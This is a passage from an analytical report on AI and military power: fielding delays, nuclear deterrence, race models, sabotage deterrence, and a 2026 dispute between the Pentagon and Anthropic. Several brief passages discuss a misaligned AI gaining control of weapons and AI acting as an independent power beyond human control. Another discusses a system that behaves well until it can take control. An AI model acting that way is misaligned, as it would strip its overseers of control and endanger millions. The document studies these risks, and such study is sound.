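| Fielding | Planning deliveries and maintenance | Moving equipment, preparing bases, connecting communications |
| Training | Simulators, draft tactics | Exercises with real units, earning commanders' trust |

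The political scientist James Fearon describes the same problem in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). If AI found a way to make drone swarms work, people would still have to make thousands of small decisions to set up factories and production processes and to turn the drones into a working military unit. These people want different things and have information they don't share. Fearon therefore thinks the largest military gains may go to the state that best uses AI to make its defence industry more efficient, which depends heavily on how well its government works.

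Others who have studied military adoption agree. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, compared armed forces that cannot absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut". He was speaking in an interview for *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), which draws on interviews with senior security officials and experts.

### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose state A is six months ahead of state B, and both need two years to turn a finished design into a weapon in service. Submarines and combat aircraft usually take much longer, while armies at war have modified small drones within weeks.

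At today's pace of research, state A finishes a weapon design in month 0 and fields the weapon in month 24. State B finishes the same design in month 6 and fields its weapon in month 30, so A has the weapon to itself for six months.

Now suppose that AI makes A's weapons research ten times faster from month 0, and that B gets the same boost in month 6. In those six months, A does research that would have taken five years at the old pace. But A's soldiers get no new weapons until month 24, and by then its laboratories are 20 years' worth of research ahead of the first one. When B fields its first new weapon in month 30, A's newest weapon is five years' worth of research more advanced.

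| | Today's pace, two-year fielding | Ten times faster, two-year fielding | Ten times faster, two-week fielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fields its first new weapon | Month 24 | Month 24 | Month 0.5 |
| B fields the same weapon | Month 30 | Month 30 | Month 6.5 |
| A's lead in fielded weapons at that point, in research at the old pace | 6 months | 5 years | 5 years |

Faster research thus makes A's eventual lead ten times as large but does not make it arrive any sooner. B has up to two years to notice new factories and test flights and to prepare a defence, which may not need advanced AI. In the last column, which might describe a cyberweapon, B has almost no warning.

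A two-year fielding time does not protect B forever. Pruet and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, imagine that by 2030 AI has made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have advanced as far as it would have in a century at the old rate. The US Navy would not yet have deployed the last of its twelve planned Columbia-class submarines, but the science of finding them would already be fifty years beyond what planners had expected by the end of that last submarine's life. A state that depends on equipment built to last for decades can be slow to respond even to a threat it sees coming.

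### Intelligence is not power

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, makes a broader argument in which the delays between invention and use are central. They distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more control over the world, because of better knowledge and tools. A cleverer machine would likewise need access to equipment, money and institutions before it could do much.

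"Normal" can describe technologies as important as electricity and the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor divide a technology's spread into invention, innovation (turning the invention into useful products) and diffusion (people and organisations adopting them). A review in Jotwell, an online law journal, illustrates these stages with a new language model, a legal research tool built on it, and law firms adopting that tool widely. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that diffusion in safety-critical fields lags decades behind what the technology can do, because institutions and regulators move slowly.

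Few decisions are more safety-critical than a disarming nuclear strike, so the argument applies strongly there. It applies less well to ordinary war, because armies accept unreliable equipment if the alternative is losing. Fearon notes that drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine hold back Russia. AI laboratories also adopt their own systems quickly, as Anthropic's figures for AI-led research show. A state's research lead could therefore keep growing while its armed forces were still learning to use earlier results.

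*AI is not normal technology*, a LessWrong reply to an earlier essay, accepts that diffusion is slow in safety-critical settings but expects AI to change human life more than any earlier technology. Both pieces can be right about the next few years. They differ most over what happens once AI can do the organisational work of adoption itself. Even then, someone with authority would have to trust the AI with weapons.

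### Wonder weapons that need little new industry

Some routes to dominance avoid most of the stages that slow down a new missile. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes asking what materials each route needs, how long an actor would need to control the AI, and what could counter it. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium, and biological weapons need a laboratory, but cyberweapons need only a computer.

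RAND, an American research organisation that advises the government on defence, has made cyberattack its main example of a sudden military advantage. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked US senators to imagine a laboratory whose next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the best 1% of people. A state with such a model might find and exploit so many weaknesses at once that its rival could not strike back in cyberspace. He calls this a "splendid first cyber strike". It is one of five problems that he says AGI could create:

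- a decisive "wonder weapon" might suddenly emerge and give the first state to have it a large advantage;
- AGI might shift the balance of power more broadly, favouring states that adopt it well over those that merely invent it first;
- people without expertise might learn to build highly destructive weapons;
- AI systems might act as independent powers, possibly beyond human control;
- the pursuit of AGI might itself cause instability, even if leaders were wrong about what AGI could do.

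Mitre describes these as possibilities and gives no probabilities. The cyber example is more credible since models from several companies broke into real systems during tests in 2026. But breaking into some systems is far easier than disabling every system a military needs at once. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair weaknesses, and can restore some damaged networks within days or weeks. Fearon adds that once cyberattacks become common, commanders may trust their own equipment less, which could make them more reluctant to start a war.

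Fearon thinks neither a wonder weapon nor a general shift in power is likely enough to justify intensive arms racing or a preventive attack. He worries more about individuals and small groups getting access to biological weapons. He does not offer a considered view on whether AI could become an independent power, which is the problem closest to loss of control.

Persuasion also needs almost no factories. AI could tailor propaganda to each citizen of a rival country, blackmail officials or impersonate leaders. Fearon concedes that little could be done against an AI that could make large majorities believe whatever its owner wanted, but he considers that fanciful and expects more distrust and division instead. A divided rival would be weaker, but it could still retaliate from its submarines.

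Cheap drones lie in between, because existing factories can make them but a large war uses up enormous numbers of them. According to ScienceBlog, a RAND analysis describes a force of 950 simple drones that beats a smaller force of better ones. The analysis uses a First World War-era model in which fighting strength rises with the square of numbers. Under that model, 300 advanced drones would each have to be nine times as effective as a simple drone to match a force of 900 simple ones.

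In that kind of war, having more factories may matter more than having better AI. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) recommends that the US military use AI to support mass, deception, cyber resilience and "mission command", in which junior commanders decide how to achieve a goal. China makes most of the world's small commercial drones, so an American lead in software would not automatically lead to an advantage in drone warfare.

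### Why nuclear weapons are the hardest test

In the 1960s the strategist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a state with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. A state far weaker than its rival can therefore still be very dangerous to invade. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, but have had little success forcing its government to give up anything it considers vital.

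Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can outbid the stronger if it cares more about the outcome. Superior AI would make a state stronger, but a nuclear-armed rival could still outbid it.

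To become militarily dominant, the leading state would have to eliminate its rival's second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani examined whether AI could help in "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?", a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, and in an interview with 80,000 Hours. They describe three methods: destroying the weapons before anyone can launch them, disabling the nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems that carry launch orders, and shooting down whatever the rival launches. Against a large arsenal, an attacker would probably need all three at once, because a partial success in one would warn the rest of the rival's forces.

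#### Submarines

Seawater blocks radar, so navies search for submarines mainly by sound, across tens of millions of square miles of noisy ocean. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, detectors that sense the magnetic effect of a steel hull, and satellites that scan the surface for wakes. It could also direct fleets of underwater drones.

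The defender could respond by jamming sensors or playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Winter-Levy cites research by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable means of retaliation for at least 20 years. A temporary advantage does have some precedent, though. Between the 1960s and 1980s the US Navy was at times quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, though never good enough to destroy them all at once. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic.

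#### Mobile missiles

Russia, China and North Korea carry some of their missiles on large vehicles that crews can hide in tunnels, under bridges or beneath netting. Finding these vehicles is a more promising use of AI, because the United States already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine.

The main gain would come from acting on newer information. A launcher that travels at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 30 kilometres of where a satellite saw it half an hour ago, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. Five minutes after the sighting, the area is about 80 square kilometres, which takes far fewer warheads to cover. But the defender has cheap ways to counter this. Doubling the launcher's speed quadruples the area, and decoys multiply the number of vehicles an attacker must follow.

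#### Command systems

American nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) has more than 150 component systems, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. Some countries' command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, too deep for even a direct nuclear hit to destroy. AI doesn't help an attacker much with those, since the difficulty is destroying them rather than finding them. Winter-Levy regards cyberattack as the most plausible way to attack NC3 and the hardest to assess. A cyberattack might only delay a launch order, but that could give the attacker time to destroy more weapons.

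An attacker can't test malware on an enemy's real nuclear command network without risking discovery, and the victim might mistake the test for the start of a nuclear attack. Even destroying the command system might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions to follow if the country has been destroyed. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system meant to trigger retaliation if an attack killed the leadership.

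### Why 95% is not enough

Suppose a country has 400 warheads in separate places, and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. On average, 20 would survive. The chance of destroying all 400 is 0.95^400, or about one in 800 million. To have even a 50% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.8% chance of destroying each one.

Missile defence would help the attacker but would have to be extremely good. If the defender launched its 20 surviving warheads and the attacker's interceptors had a 90% chance of stopping each one, two would get through on average, and the chance of stopping all 20 would be about 12%. Two nuclear explosions in large cities could kill millions of people.

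Real warheads are more clustered than this. A single submarine may carry as many as 200, according to Winter-Levy. If an attacker had a 95% chance of sinking each of five submarines, at least one would escape 23% of the time. These calculations also treat each attempt as independent, but the outcomes would be correlated. A sensor that detected one submarine might detect them all, and a decoy that fooled the sensor once might fool it every time. Complete success is therefore more likely than one in 800 million, but disastrous failure is also more likely than the calculations suggest, and the attacker could not learn from a realistic rehearsal which to expect.

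Analysts disagree about how much partial success matters. Most academic theorists hold that a state that lost even a few cities would have won nothing, so destroying 90% of an enemy's weapons achieves little. US policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. The disagreement is partly political, and better AI would not settle it. But if AI raised the expected success rate from 50% to 95%, a leader who already believed that nuclear war was unavoidable might be more tempted to strike first.

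### Limits on prediction and defence

Fearon's doubts are more about reliability than cleverness. Thousands of pieces of hardware would have to work correctly, in the right order, in an operation nobody had ever carried out. AI could run simulations, but these would depend on assumptions about an enemy doing its best to deceive. The defender could also choose routes and hiding places by tossing coins in private, and no amount of intelligence could predict those choices without access to the results of the tosses.

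According to Fearon, RAND researcher Edward Geist goes further and thinks that combining all the sensor data needed for a disarming strike may be computationally intractable, meaning that no possible computer could do it in time. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far himself. The case against a disarming strike does not require so strong a claim, because an attack that was merely unreliable would already deter most leaders. AI could also help the side that is hiding its forces. An article in War on the Rocks suggested that deception could be AI's "killer app" in war.

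National missile defence faces similar problems. It has to track missiles moving at about 20 times the speed of sound, tell warheads from decoys and hit the warheads, in under 30 minutes. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a shield that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile shield would leave other ways to deliver a nuclear bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that steers itself across oceans, and a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into a rival's cities.

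### The case that AI could break deterrence

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the most detailed recent argument on the other side. It accepts that a disarming strike has been out of reach, but attributes this to cost rather than physics. An attacker would have to prevent the rival from launching on warning (firing before the incoming warheads land), find its submarines and mobile launchers, destroy its silos, intercept surviving missiles, and overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons.

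He estimates that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build. The leading state could then afford large constellations of radar and laser satellites to search for submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads, which might reduce deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands and make leaders more willing to attack.

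The cost estimate is the weakest part of the argument. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, in which research takes 28–48% of spending, administration and sales 21–22%, and the direct cost of products and launches 31–51%. If AI made research and administration free, total costs would fall only about two- to threefold. A tenfold fall would also require direct costs to drop by a factor of three to five. Pimpale partly answers this by arguing that parts are expensive mostly because of the engineering behind them. A device that satellites use to find their orientation, for example, can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand.

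His missile defence example depends on an even larger change. He starts with a $1 million missile and a $10 million interceptor, then supposes that the interceptor's price falls a hundredfold, to $100,000. A tenfold fall would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile it stops, before counting cheap decoys. The advantage would also shrink as the other state's AI improved and cut that state's costs.

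The sensors have physical limits too. According to Pimpale, satellite radar can detect the wakes of moving submarines only in certain conditions, and lasers need clear weather. The best reading of his argument is that deterrence depends partly on prices, which a long-lasting AI lead could change. The argument does not show that a lead of a few months would be enough, since rivals would see the satellites and interceptors going up.

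### A sudden lead

Winter-Levy's main question is whether a state can turn AI into military advantage faster than its rivals can adapt. If it can, the rivals will be temporarily vulnerable, and the danger might be greatest when no other state can detect the advantage. For example, a state could use new AI to find mobile launchers in satellite images it already has, without building anything. This resembles the earlier two-week example. Submarines would be less threatened because existing sensors collect little useful data about them, so a country that relied mainly on mobile launchers would be most exposed.

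Even with a lead in AI, a state's leaders would have to decide to act on it. Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. Acting on that would mean launching hundreds of warheads based on a claim that nobody could test. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 but did not use that advantage to disarm the Soviet Union. Its technical superiority also failed to give it political control in Vietnam or Afghanistan.

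These are reasons to expect restraint, but a misaligned AI with control of weapons might not share a president's fear of losing cities. It might also need less than a decisive strategic advantage if it could achieve its aims without ruling the world afterwards.

Rivals may respond well before anyone can carry out a disarming strike. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports that RAND, after workshops in 2017, warned that even a modest improvement in tracking missiles might make a state feel much less secure. A worried government could make retaliation more certain by building more warheads, moving its launchers faster or letting junior officers order a launch, but each measure would also make an accident more likely.

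## Does an arms race make loss of control more likely?

A government that fears a rival's lead in AI can speed up its own work by spending less time on safety. Racing therefore probably makes loss of control more likely, although a government that is well ahead could use its lead to be more careful. In 2026 the Pentagon openly accepted some risk of misalignment to adopt military AI sooner. There is much less evidence that any government is racing to build superintelligence.

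### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled this trade between safety and speed as a contest to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

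A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose two teams are racing, e and µ both equal 1, and neither team knows its own or the other's capability. If both choose complete safety, each has an even chance of winning and there is no risk of disaster. But a team that cuts its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by one point, which raises its expected utility by 0.01. The cut also adds a one-point risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected utility by 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so both teams cut safety.

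The teams stop cutting safety at a level of 0.5. At that level, the winner's AI fails and causes a disaster half the time, so winning is worth half as much as it would be with complete safety. Cutting safety by another 0.01 would add 0.005 to a team's expected payoff through a better chance of winning and subtract 0.005 through a higher chance of failure. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had stayed completely safe.

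The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

Lower enmity between teams makes every case safer, because each team minds losing less. Adding teams makes every case in the table more dangerous. A team with four rivals would probably lose even if it were careful, so it gives up less by taking risks.

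A team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions more because it has little to lose. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is limited by the size of its lead, since a more careful leader would give the runner-up an incentive to cut precautions and overtake it. In the model, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the level of enmity between teams. With full enmity, a lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of only 10%, and a lead of 0.4 allows 40%.

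Races are safer when skill matters more than cutting corners, which the model represents by a larger µ. If µ is 3 and two teams have full enmity, the risk is zero when no team knows any team's capability, 15% when each team knows only its own, and 30% when all capabilities are public. Extra teams can also reduce the risk when µ is high. If µ is 5, enmity (e) is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is rarely weak, so the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

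### What the model leaves out

These percentages describe imaginary teams and are not forecasts. Each team chooses once, knows exactly how much risk it is taking, and cannot make or enforce an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues also excluded enmity above 1, which would describe a government that prefers a global disaster to its rival's victory.

Real developers don't know how safe their systems are. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that even people trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. A race then favours whoever is most optimistic. If ten laboratories made honest but different estimates of the same danger, the one with the lowest estimate would have the least reason to wait.

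The model could also overestimate the danger, since it assumes that every precaution slows development. Armed forces need systems that follow orders, and a company that finds a fault early may avoid a long delay later. But a system might behave well until it can take control, and precautions against that offer no such military or commercial benefit before it is too late.

Later models change some of these assumptions. *To regulate or not* (2019) describes a race with many rounds, in which teams earn money from intermediate products and unsafe teams risk being caught and earning nothing. Ignoring safety is then much riskier in a long race. If the chance of being caught is 10% a round, an unsafe team has a 73% chance of getting through three rounds undetected but only a 12% chance of getting through twenty. Recursive self-improvement could shorten the last part of a race, and teams gain the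 most from ignoring safety when the time left is short.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a bleaker result by treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither defected. In its model, each state values its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. If alignment work slows capability growth, both states cut that work to the minimum. This follows almost directly from the assumptions, because the formula for what states value leaves out the harm from a disaster.

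The result can change when states take that harm into account. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a game in which two states choose between racing and a moratorium, and racing reduces safety from 1 to 0.85. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. The table shows a simplified version in which the states are equally capable, a state that races alone always wins, and a disaster is worth 0 to both.

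| What the two states do | Payoff to the first state if W = 0.2 | Payoff to the first state if W = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| The first races alone | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| The second races alone | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Both race | 0.77 | 0.60 |

When W is 0.6, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if they had paused. When W is 0.2, a state does better by pausing if it trusts its rival to pause, and races only if it expects its rival to race. Racing becomes the better choice against a rival that pauses once W exceeds 0.3. Whether trust would be enough for the two governments to pause therefore depends on how much they think the winner would gain.

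Leaders who expect advanced AI to give them a decisive strategic advantage may race to build it even if Fearon's doubts about such an advantage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, are justified.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the Armstrong model with a promise by companies to share extremely large profits. This would reduce how much the losers lose, as lower enmity does. States would find it harder to make such a promise, because they can give away money more easily than military superiority.

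*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a race in which companies can watch one another's progress and respond, while their research creates a danger they all share. Knowing about rivals' progress is more useful here than in a race where each company chooses only once, because a company can slow down on condition that others do. But outsiders see a company's new capabilities only after a delay, and a long delay would let a company that cheated get far ahead before anyone reacted.

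### The case for racing

People who favour racing can accept everything in the Armstrong model. They argue that somebody will build superintelligence, and that a hostile or careless state might do so if a more careful one holds back. A hostile state could use it to impose a permanent tyranny even if the AI worked perfectly, so the danger could increase if only the more careful side paused.

They also argue that a lead gives a state time to work on safety, and the public-information version of the model supports this. A state that is far enough ahead can pause before the most dangerous step, study its systems and still finish first. With a six-month lead, for example, it could spend five months on tests. Without a lead, it would have to skip the tests or let a rival finish first.

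But the leader has to know roughly how far behind its rival is, recognise that it has reached the dangerous step, and stop while its generals and companies are urging it to continue. Each state can also believe that it is the careful one. If one speeds up to widen its lead and the other matches it, the gap stays the same and both have less time.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains why the lost time is hard to make up. It uses a simple picture from Carlsmith, in which AI is safe as long as its capabilities stay below the level its developer knows how to handle. Safety research raises that level, but much of this research needs access to recent systems. Suppose researchers need six months with each generation of AI to learn how to control the next. They finish in time if generations arrive every eight months, but if racing cuts the interval to four, they do only two-thirds of the work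 before the next generation arrives, however much they know about older systems.

This argument would be weaker if AI sped up safety research as much as everything else. Some safety work, such as watching how systems behave in use, would still take time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that racing will take money and staff away from safety, encourage secrecy and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

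In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the main reason to race to superintelligence, that it might give its owner overwhelming military power, is also a reason not to race. If superintelligence would provide that power, rivals have reason to go to war to prevent its development, an uncontrolled system would be extremely dangerous, and whoever controlled one could overpower democratic institutions at home. The argument is weaker against a state that only wants to keep up than against people who want to race for that power, because such a state may expect to lose a great deal by falling behind even if superintelligence falls short of total dominance.

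Katzke and Futerman prefer international cooperation, and some researchers want an outright halt to work on superintelligence. A halt would remove the pressure to cut corners, but only if each side could verify that the other had stopped. Inspectors could count chips and watch large data centres, but progress in software alone would be much harder to detect. Enforcement can also be violent. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* describes one proposal under which the members of an agreement should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence.)

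### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that threats of sabotage could restrain a race even without a treaty. If one state seemed close to building superintelligence alone, its rivals would fear that it would dominate them or lose control of its AI, so they would threaten to disable the project first. That threat would discourage anyone from trying. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Rivals might secretly corrupt a training run, launch a cyberattack on a data centre or, as IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes, physically strike the computing and energy infrastructure that training needs.

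The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, in which a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a state instead threatens to attack a project before it has harmed anyone, which *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) calls preventive sabotage. For that threat to work, the attacker must be able to do four things.

Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show what its chips are doing. A country would probably need spies, hackers or inspectors to tell an attempt at runaway self-improvement from an ordinary training run. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could reach only tentative conclusions about how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

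MIRI argues that MAIM needs an agreed red line at a level of AI progress that rivals can detect and interrupt early enough to prevent AI smarter than people. A line drawn at full automation of AI research might leave only weeks to act, and one drawn at partial automation would be useless because leading companies have already crossed it.

A cyberattack may not stop an AI project for long, because companies can keep copies of a model in several places and restart a damaged training run. If each attack delayed the project by three months and the attacker needed six months to break in again, the project would still advance at half its old speed. Destroying chips and power stations would delay it longer but would look much more like war.

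After sabotaging a rival's project, the attacker would have to stop its own too. Otherwise, the victim would reasonably see the sabotage as an attempt to win the race and would have good reason to retaliate. A state that expected sabotage whatever it did would also gain nothing by holding back.

The largest objection is that sabotage could start the war it is meant to prevent. A US president might respond with force to a missile strike on a data centre on American soil. A cyberattack is less obviously an act of war, but its victim might not know who did it or whether more attacks were coming. A data centre could also fail by accident during a crisis, and its owner might blame a rival. The threat of sabotage could also encourage a project's builders to rush through the final and most dangerous stage in secret, because the project would be safest from attack once it had succeeded.

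China and the United States would also have to believe that the danger justified such a risk. According to IAPS, the MAIM argument rests partly on the premise that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States builds superintelligence alone. If China's leaders thought their nuclear weapons would still deter an attack, they would have less reason to start a war over a data centre. Governments have decided both for and against attacking a rival's nuclear programme. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, but American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and decided against it.

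Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answered critics by arguing that superpowers would want to sabotage rivals' AI projects whether or not anyone endorsed it, because none would let a rival turn an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. On this view, governments can only choose how well they prepare. The original paper suggested that they tell one another in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside those centres.

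This is a good answer to people who think MAIM invents a danger, but it is less convincing as a reason to expect stability. Building datacenters far from cities would reduce civilian deaths but could make leaders more willing to strike. Openness would make rival projects easier to detect, but in the Armstrong model the same knowledge can make a race more dangerous. Openness helps only if states respond to what they learn by slowing down or bargaining, instead of cutting safety to catch up.

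Several RAND researchers propose ways to reduce the temptation to attack. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, drawing on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. If an attack could not do lasting damage, a rival would have less reason to try one. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances.

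Resilience undermines MAIM, because MAIM depends on AI projects staying vulnerable. If both countries protected their data centres well, neither could stop the other's project by sabotage. That would make a war over AI less likely but remove one of the few checks on a reckless project. A country that followed RAND's advice would therefore need some other way to reassure its rival, such as inspections or agreed limits on self-improvement.

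### The Pentagon's two policies on speed

The Pentagon's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". It states that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment. Armstrong's teams face a similar choice. The Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Defense Department, has directed that the newest commercial models reach the armed forces within 30 days of public release. Suppliers' ability to meet this schedule is to be a main criterion when the department buys AI.

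Secretary Pete Hegseth also told officials to remove obstacles to rapid use, including those in testing and certification, and to weigh risks "as if we were at war". A new board can waive requirements not set by law. One of seven priority projects is to develop AI agents for tasks from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to attacking it.

President Trump's June memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is more balanced. He ordered agencies to adopt AI faster and promised a "decisive and enduring AI advantage", but he also ordered them to make sure their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when needed. It makes research on these qualities a priority and calls for a site to test AI for national security,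 if Congress provides the money.

The same memorandum forbids companies from disabling or materially changing an AI system that the government depends on unless the government knows and approves. This protects soldiers from a supplier that switches off their software during a battle. It also means a company that discovered a dangerous flaw in a model would need official approval before changing or withdrawing the version in military use. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

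Two former officials assessed the memorandum for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Vinh Nguyen sees an attempt to require both speed and safeguards. Michael Horowitz finds more continuity than change from President Biden's policy but questions whether people will trust this White House to carry out the parts about accountability.

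Both documents are good evidence that a government will give up some safety for speed when it thinks it is in a race. But they mainly describe a race to adopt AI that commercial companies have already built. Neither mentions superintelligence or orders anyone to speed up self-improvement, though both have classified annexes that might. They could still indirectly affect a race toward self-improvement, because the 30-day rule rewards companies whose newest models are ready for military use soon after release.

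### The dispute over Anthropic's limits

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over how the armed forces could use Anthropic's Claude models. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under a policy that banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

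In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. He offered to help the department move to another supplier.

At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said the department had many other suppliers that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would either declare it a supply chain risk or obtain Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply the government. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth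 barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had acted under two procurement laws. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could secretly access deployed models and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI, which left only officials' distrust of the company.

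On 25 September, by contrast, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation before it, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had exceeded neither the law nor the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. One of the three judges dissented. At a hearing in May, Katsas had worried that the model was "still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

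On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Hegseth's remark about other suppliers shows how competition between companies can weaken safety limits. A company that keeps its limits may lose business to one that doesn't, and every supplier could see what happened to Anthropic when it refused. Yet Anthropic kept its limits, so competition did not force every company to drop them. The department also had a serious argument that elected governments, not companies, should decide which lawful military operations to carry out.

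The dispute provides little evidence about how fast anyone will build superintelligence. Anthropic's two limits applied to customers' use of Claude, not to the company's own use of AI to develop its next models. These American decisions also don't show what China's government would do if the United States slowed down, which is the most important unknown for both the case for racing and the case for a halt.

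## How could AI in weapons and nuclear command lead to catastrophe?

AI no more capable than today's could help start a nuclear war by giving false warnings or bad advice to the people who control nuclear weapons. It would not have to be misaligned, improve itself or launch anything. Fighting could also spread faster than leaders can follow if both sides let machines choose how to respond. A more distant danger is that armed forces with few soldiers would have few people able to refuse orders from a general planning a coup or an AI system outside human control.

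### What armed forces use AI for now

Most military AI processes information. It sorts satellite images, plans deliveries, predicts which engines will fail and searches computer networks for weaknesses. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video, because its analysts had more footage than they could watch. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, the software finds objects of interest much faster than analysts do, and people decide what to do about them.

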